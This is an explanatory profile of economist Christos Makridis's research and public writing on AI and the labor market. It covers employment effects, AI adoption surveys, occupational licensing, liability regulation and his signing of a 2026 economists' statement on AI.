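Makridis and Johnston discussed the finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in their article but credited it to Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who wrote a different paper, on an AI assistant for customer support. Makridis and Johnston also described the finding as a decline in software development and customer service, but it is broader, because the gap remains when computer occupations and technology firms are left out.

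They reply that occupations can shrink while sectors grow. In a sector with 100 customer service agents and 900 other workers, a 20% fall in the first group and a 6% rise in the second would increase total employment from 1,000 to 1,034. Studies of the occupation and of the sector would then find opposite results, and both would be right. The ADP sample also follows a fixed set of firms and includes few very small ones, so it can miss jobs at new businesses.

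The logic is sound, but Makridis and Johnston also wrote that this is "exactly what has happened." Their employer records count jobs by industry, not occupation, so the records alone cannot show workers moving from one kind of job to another. The evidence for such moves is indirect and comes from the wage estimates and the split by turnover.

The two studies agree more than the exchange suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide job loss either. Employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They also found that the declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI complements workers. Johnston and Makridis found a similar split.

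The findings on young workers are harder to reconcile, because one study shows them with larger wage gains and the other shows them falling behind in employment. Both could be true, since wage estimates cover only people who have jobs. If employers hire fewer beginners and choose the strongest, average pay among young workers can rise while fewer of them find work. The studies also cover different periods. Johnston and Makridis's data end in 2024, and the employment gap for young workers has widened since then.

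*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked large Danish surveys on chatbot use to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers reported being more productive, but the effects on earnings and recorded hours were precisely estimated and close to zero.

Makridis and Johnston answered that comparing users with non-users in the same occupation misses wider effects, such as a region attracting new firms because its programmers have become more productive. This is a fair point about regional growth, although Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect across whole workplaces. Makridis and Johnston also argued that collective bargaining, which covers roughly 82% of workers in Denmark and about 12% in the United States, slows changes in pay. This could explain why earnings did not change, but it is a weaker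 explanation for why hours stayed the same.

### From exposure to actual use

Exposure scores do not show who actually uses AI. Makridis's other recent studies use Gallup's worker surveys to measure this, and their main results are associations.

*AI Utilization and Economic Performance* is the study closest to the Johnston paper. Makridis wrote it with Highfill and Samuels, two economists who have worked on AI in the accounts of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that calculates US GDP. They measured the share of workers in each state and industry who used AI frequently between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and compared it with output, employment and earnings in the same sectors from 2016 to 2024. Sectors with more frequent use had stronger output growth after 2020. Employment was higher too, but the estimate was too imprecise to support a firm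 conclusion.

Gallup measured AI use after the growth it is meant to help explain, so Makridis and colleagues have to assume that today's heavy users were also early ones. Sectors that did well after the pandemic may simply have had more money to spend on AI. The researchers call their estimates "descriptive rather than causal." They also tried a Census Bureau survey of employers, rather than workers, about AI use and did not find the same output pattern. That survey's data vary only by industry, so they cannot be used to compare states, but the mismatch is a reason for caution.

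In an earlier paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, his co-authors Highfill and Samuels found that AI raised productivity in their main model, but the results were less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

### Managers and AI strategy

Makridis, the sole author of the 2026 working paper on managers and AI adoption, finds that the share of employees who frequently use AI rose from 9.7% in 2023 to 12.1% in 2024 and 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the later growth came from occasional users becoming frequent ones. By early 2026, nearly 46% of workers in households earning $180,000 or more were frequent users, compared with about 19% in households earning under $48,000. The share was about 60% in technology and 15% in hospitality, travel and food.

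Employees who said their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, after controls for demographics and other workplace practices. This was by far the strongest predictor. Trust in leadership still predicted frequent use once strategy was in the model, but the difference was less than 2 points.

The 27-point difference doesn't show what an employer would gain by announcing a strategy. The same person reports both the strategy and the AI use, and someone who uses AI every day is more likely to know the company's plans. Makridis suggests that employees infer a strategy from how their managers behave, since feedback from managers was the best predictor of whether employees saw one.

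He also studied how AI use relates to engagement and burnout, measured in standard deviations. Without a clear strategy, frequent use was associated with almost no difference in engagement (−0.014) and with more burnout (0.115). With a clear strategy, the engagement figure was 0.213 higher, making it positive at about 0.20, and the burnout figure was 0.074 lower. Makridis writes that the sign flips for burnout as well, but the result is about 0.04, which is smaller but still positive. Among people who changed employers, the burnout figure with a clear strategy is also about 0.04 (0.272 − 0.234).

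The extra engagement associated with combining frequent AI use and a clear strategy falls from 0.213 to 0.064 when the comparison follows the same people over time, so most of the original figure reflected lasting differences between people or changes that affected everyone. In the same kind of comparison, frequent users who trusted their leaders reported productivity gains 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations larger, though these are workers' own judgments rather than measured output.

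### Party and AI use

Makridis and Nicholas Bloom, his former adviser, used the panel to compare AI use among Democrats and Republicans. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), first released in February, reported that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI frequently in late 2025. The paper counted independents with the party they had most recently named and left out people who had only ever been independent.

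Over 2024 and 2025 together, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI frequently. Controlling for education reduced the gap to 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. In the sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. When the model included demographics, occupation, industry and state, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to use AI frequently.

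The evidence that the gap shrinks is stronger than the evidence that it reverses. Democrats were still 1.6 points ahead after controlling for occupation alone. They fell behind only in the model with the most controls, which also excluded more than a fifth of the responses because of missing data. Bloom and Makridis conclude that the raw gap mostly reflects education and the kinds of jobs people have, and their figures support that.

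Bloom and Makridis later revised the paper with data from the first quarter of 2026, when 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans were frequent users. Differences in education and jobs again accounted for this gap. In the first version, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their jobs to technology within five years, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the revision, that gap was 4.2 points, and differences in education and jobs did not account for it.

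## Op-eds and public positions on AI

Makridis writes often for newspapers and magazines, mostly about subjects other than AI. His Reason Foundation biography credits him with "300 stories in the popular press," a count that may include journalists' articles about his research.

An online archive of Makridis's op-eds runs up to 2025. Its latest 20 pieces appeared in ten outlets, including Fortune, Fox News, City Journal and the cryptocurrency site Cointelegraph. None is mainly about AI, and six are about cryptocurrency or other digital money. In more than half, Makridis presents his own research to general readers. His co-authors include William Larson on mortgages, Majeed Simaan on sustainable investing, and Corey DeAngelis on school spending.

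Makridis usually prefers private markets to government programs. He wants private companies rather than central banks to issue digital dollars, and he supports letting parents use public funding at other schools. But in 2024 he called for stricter rules on software.

### The case for moving between jobs

In spring 2026 Makridis wrote about AI and work for The Conversation and, with Johnston, for ProMarket. Makridis and Johnston were responding in part to a widely shared Citrini Research scenario, written as a memo from 2028, in which AI layoffs push US unemployment above 10% and the stock market falls 38%. They argued that data through 2024 do not support the idea that AI is destroying jobs on a large scale, but they also rejected the claim that everyone is sharing in the gains.

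Their policy advice follows from one result, that AI's employment gains were concentrated in states where people changed jobs often. If workers benefit from AI by moving into new roles, they reasoned, governments should make it easier to move. Limiting the use of AI would give up the productivity gains altogether. The obstacles they named were occupational licensing, benefits tied to a location, and regulation that slows the entry of new firms. But turnover may not have caused the employment gains, so this advice has weaker support than the finding that AI-exposed sectors grew.

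Makridis and Patrick McLaughlin, a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, had already argued against licensing in *Occupational licensing stifles economic growth and labor market equity*, a 2025 op-ed for the San Diego Tribune. Nearly a quarter of American workers need a license to do their jobs, including many hair stylists and plumbers. Makridis and McLaughlin used machine learning to find words such as "shall" and "must" in state regulations and match them to occupations. By this measure, restrictions had nearly tripled since 2019, with the largest increases in lower-paid work. They estimated that a 10% increase in restrictions raises an occupation's hourly wages by 2% and cuts its employment by 4%.

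They favored keeping licenses for jobs such as brain surgery and structural engineering. For more routine work, they wanted states to lower fees, drop residency requirements and recognize licenses from other states. Recognition would increase mobility the most, because without it a cosmetologist who moves to another state may have to qualify again.

The two main figures are hard to reconcile. If the estimated effect held for a near-tripling of restrictions, employment in the affected occupations would be more than a third lower than it would otherwise have been, an implausibly large difference. Either the effect weakens as restrictions accumulate, or the word count exaggerates how much harder it has become to enter these jobs, since a state can add words like "shall" to a regulation without requiring more training.

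Licensing reform also only partly fits the AI argument. Many jobs highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, require no license. Reform would help a customer service agent who wants to become a plumber, but it would do little to move people into the new AI-related roles that Makridis and Johnston have in mind.

Health insurance may be a more relevant obstacle, since people in all kinds of jobs can lose their coverage when they leave an employer. In a March 2025 op-ed for RealClearMarkets, Makridis wrote that benefits make up nearly a third of workers' compensation and can make people feel locked into their jobs. He proposed basic benefits that aren't tied to a single employer. He also suggested tax credits for small businesses that insure lower-paid staff, or penalties for large companies that leave most workers uncovered.

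### Would mobility raise workers' share?

Easier movement can make workers better off without giving them a larger share of what AI adds. If it doubled the growth of both output and total pay, workers would earn more but would still get 29 cents of each extra dollar of output.

Workers' share would increase only if pay grew faster than output. This could happen if being able to leave easily lets workers bargain for higher wages. Makridis and Johnston wrote that owners keep more of the gains where workers are less able to move, which fits this explanation. But they gave no separate figures for workers' share in high-turnover and low-turnover states, so the size of any increase is unknown.

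The licensing estimates show why the effect on pay could be positive or negative. If they also hold when restrictions are loosened, a 10% cut in restrictions would lower hourly wages in an occupation by about 2% and raise employment by about 4%. Total pay would rise by about 2% (0.98 × 1.04 ≈ 1.02), assuming hours per worker stay the same. People who could not enter the occupation before would gain, while existing license holders would earn less per hour.

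Giving employees part of the business would address the division of income more directly. In the RealClearMarkets op-ed, Makridis also supported expanding employee stock ownership plans, through which workers hold shares in their company. These holdings would have to be large, however. To raise workers' part of each extra dollar from 29 cents to 60 cents, their usual share of output, they would need to own about 44% of the claim to the other 71 cents (31/71).

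Makridis has also pointed out the limits of employee ownership. In an Inc. magazine article, he and Bill Fotsch argued that shares alone do not make employees act like owners, and that companies also need to show staff how the business makes money and involve them in improving it. Share plans may even discourage employees from changing jobs if they must stay for several years to keep their shares.

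In *Revisiting the Determinants of Economic Growth Theory*, an essay for the policy journal American Affairs, Makridis argues that "secure and rooted" workers are more likely to invest in training and adapt to new processes. He describes declining regions as places where people move away, firms close and the civic ties that support work weaken. He thinks industrial policy, meaning government support for particular industries or regions, should strengthen the conditions in which people develop and use new technology.

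Governments can support both rooted workers and labor mobility, because people can change employers without leaving their town. But recognizing out-of-state licenses and removing benefits tied to a location both make it easier to leave a struggling region. Those policies may help the people who leave while speeding up the decline that the essay warns about. Where new jobs are far from the old ones, governments would have to divide spending between helping people move and bringing work to them.

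### Fairness, liability and AI regulation

Makridis's earlier writing on AI policy was about harm from the technology itself. In *Fairness in machine learning* (Brookings Institution, 2024), Makridis and Mike Teodorescu of the University of Washington began with the risk of serious social and economic damage from unfair machine learning. They asked whether governments should regulate fairness, as the European Union had proposed by making companies liable for harmful AI, or whether standards would work better.

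Either approach requires a definition of fairness, and common definitions can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second. This is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means equal approval rates.

In UW News' *Q&A* (2024), Teodorescu compared fairness standards to quality management standards in manufacturing. Most factories follow a relatively light standard, while makers of medical products must meet a much stricter and more expensive one. He suggested that AI could have a similar division, with regular audits to check that companies still comply. This would spare low-risk products the cost of the strictest checks. However, a company that expects to fail a voluntary standard has little reason to adopt it.

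In *Moving Slow and Fixing Things*, a 2024 article for the national security site Lawfare, Makridis, Iain Nash, Scott Shackelford and Hannibal Travis argued that the United States should consider making software companies liable for losses from security failures, as the EU was doing, and requiring them to build security into products from the start. They focused mainly on binding rules because companies had been uneven in adopting the EU's voluntary security certification scheme for digital products. The EU's revised liability rules cover AI systems and can treat a failure to fix a known weakness as a defect.

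They praised the EU's AI Act for its rules on transparency and accountability but thought its risk categories were too broad. They also described a gap in a proposed companion law on liability. An injured person would have to show that the AI provider had broken its obligations under the Act, so someone harmed by a system that complied with every rule could not recover anything under the liability law.

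The Lawfare article is more favorable to regulation than the ProMarket one. In it, Makridis and his co-authors cited evidence that the EU's data protection law had reduced profits by 8% at affected companies and discouraged investment in new ones, but concluded that a lack of clear rules is worse for everyone in the long run. Two years later, in ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston listed regulation that slows new firms among the obstacles to sharing AI's gains. He could hold both views if the benefits of secure software outweigh the harm of having fewer new firms, but neither article estimates whether they do.

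Makridis does not appear to have written about catastrophic risks from AI or taken a position on a general federal AI law.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 Makridis's name appeared on a much broader warning about AI's economic effects. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement, which the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, organized with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI systems. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed by its release on July 13.

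In the four-sentence statement, the signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years. They warn that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI toward complementing people.

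They do not propose a specific policy or ask for a pause in AI research. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) noted that this vagueness helped the organizers win broad agreement. The signatories include Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right. Nearly 2,000 people had signed two days after the release, and more than 3,000 had by mid-August, according to WIRED Greece's *Η επανάσταση του AI δεν περιμένει κανέναν* (2026) ("The AI revolution waits for no one").

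The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing." He was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and he blamed preemptive government direction for weakening Europe's technology industry. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed, replied in effect that AI already has a direction. In his view, companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work, are pursuing an agenda to displace workers.

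Cochrane's objection is strongest against detailed rules for a technology that is still changing. It is weaker against better data on employment or health insurance that people can keep between jobs, because both would be useful even if AI's effects turned out to be modest.

WIRED Greece interviewed Makridis about the statement along with two other Greek signatories, Yannis Ioannides of Tufts University and Georgios Petropoulos of the University of Southern California. Petropoulos pointed to evidence that young workers are losing ground in exposed occupations, which Makridis and Johnston had said could not be extended to whole sectors. Economists could therefore sign the statement even if they read the current data differently. Loukas Velidakis (2026) then interviewed Makridis for Athens Voice on September 2 about how Greece should adapt to AI. The article, *Οι τρεις κινήσεις που χρειάζεται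 η Ελλάδα στην εποχή της AI* ("The three moves Greece needs in the age of AI"), has tags that include productivity, brain drain and the Greek diaspora.

Signing the statement is consistent with the spring articles, which found no mass displacement by 2024, because the statement concerns what could happen over the next decade. Makridis and Johnston had noted that AI kept improving after their data ended, and that the boundary between tasks it can do alone and tasks where it needs a person was moving.

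Their finding that workers did better where AI complemented them also gives some support to the statement's aim. But in the spring they advised helping workers adjust to AI, whereas the signatories also want to influence what kind of AI companies build. Makridis can support both, since a government could fund research into tools that assist workers without limiting anyone's use of AI. Acemoglu's call to redirect the industry goes well beyond what Makridis and Johnston proposed.

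The faster AI improves, the less labor mobility alone can help workers. Moving to another job helps a displaced worker only if that job needs a person and pays reasonably well. If AI can do the new jobs soon after people retrain for them, easier movement will mean changing jobs more often and gaining less each time. Workers would then depend more on owning part of the businesses that use AI, or on government support, than on their freedom to change employers.
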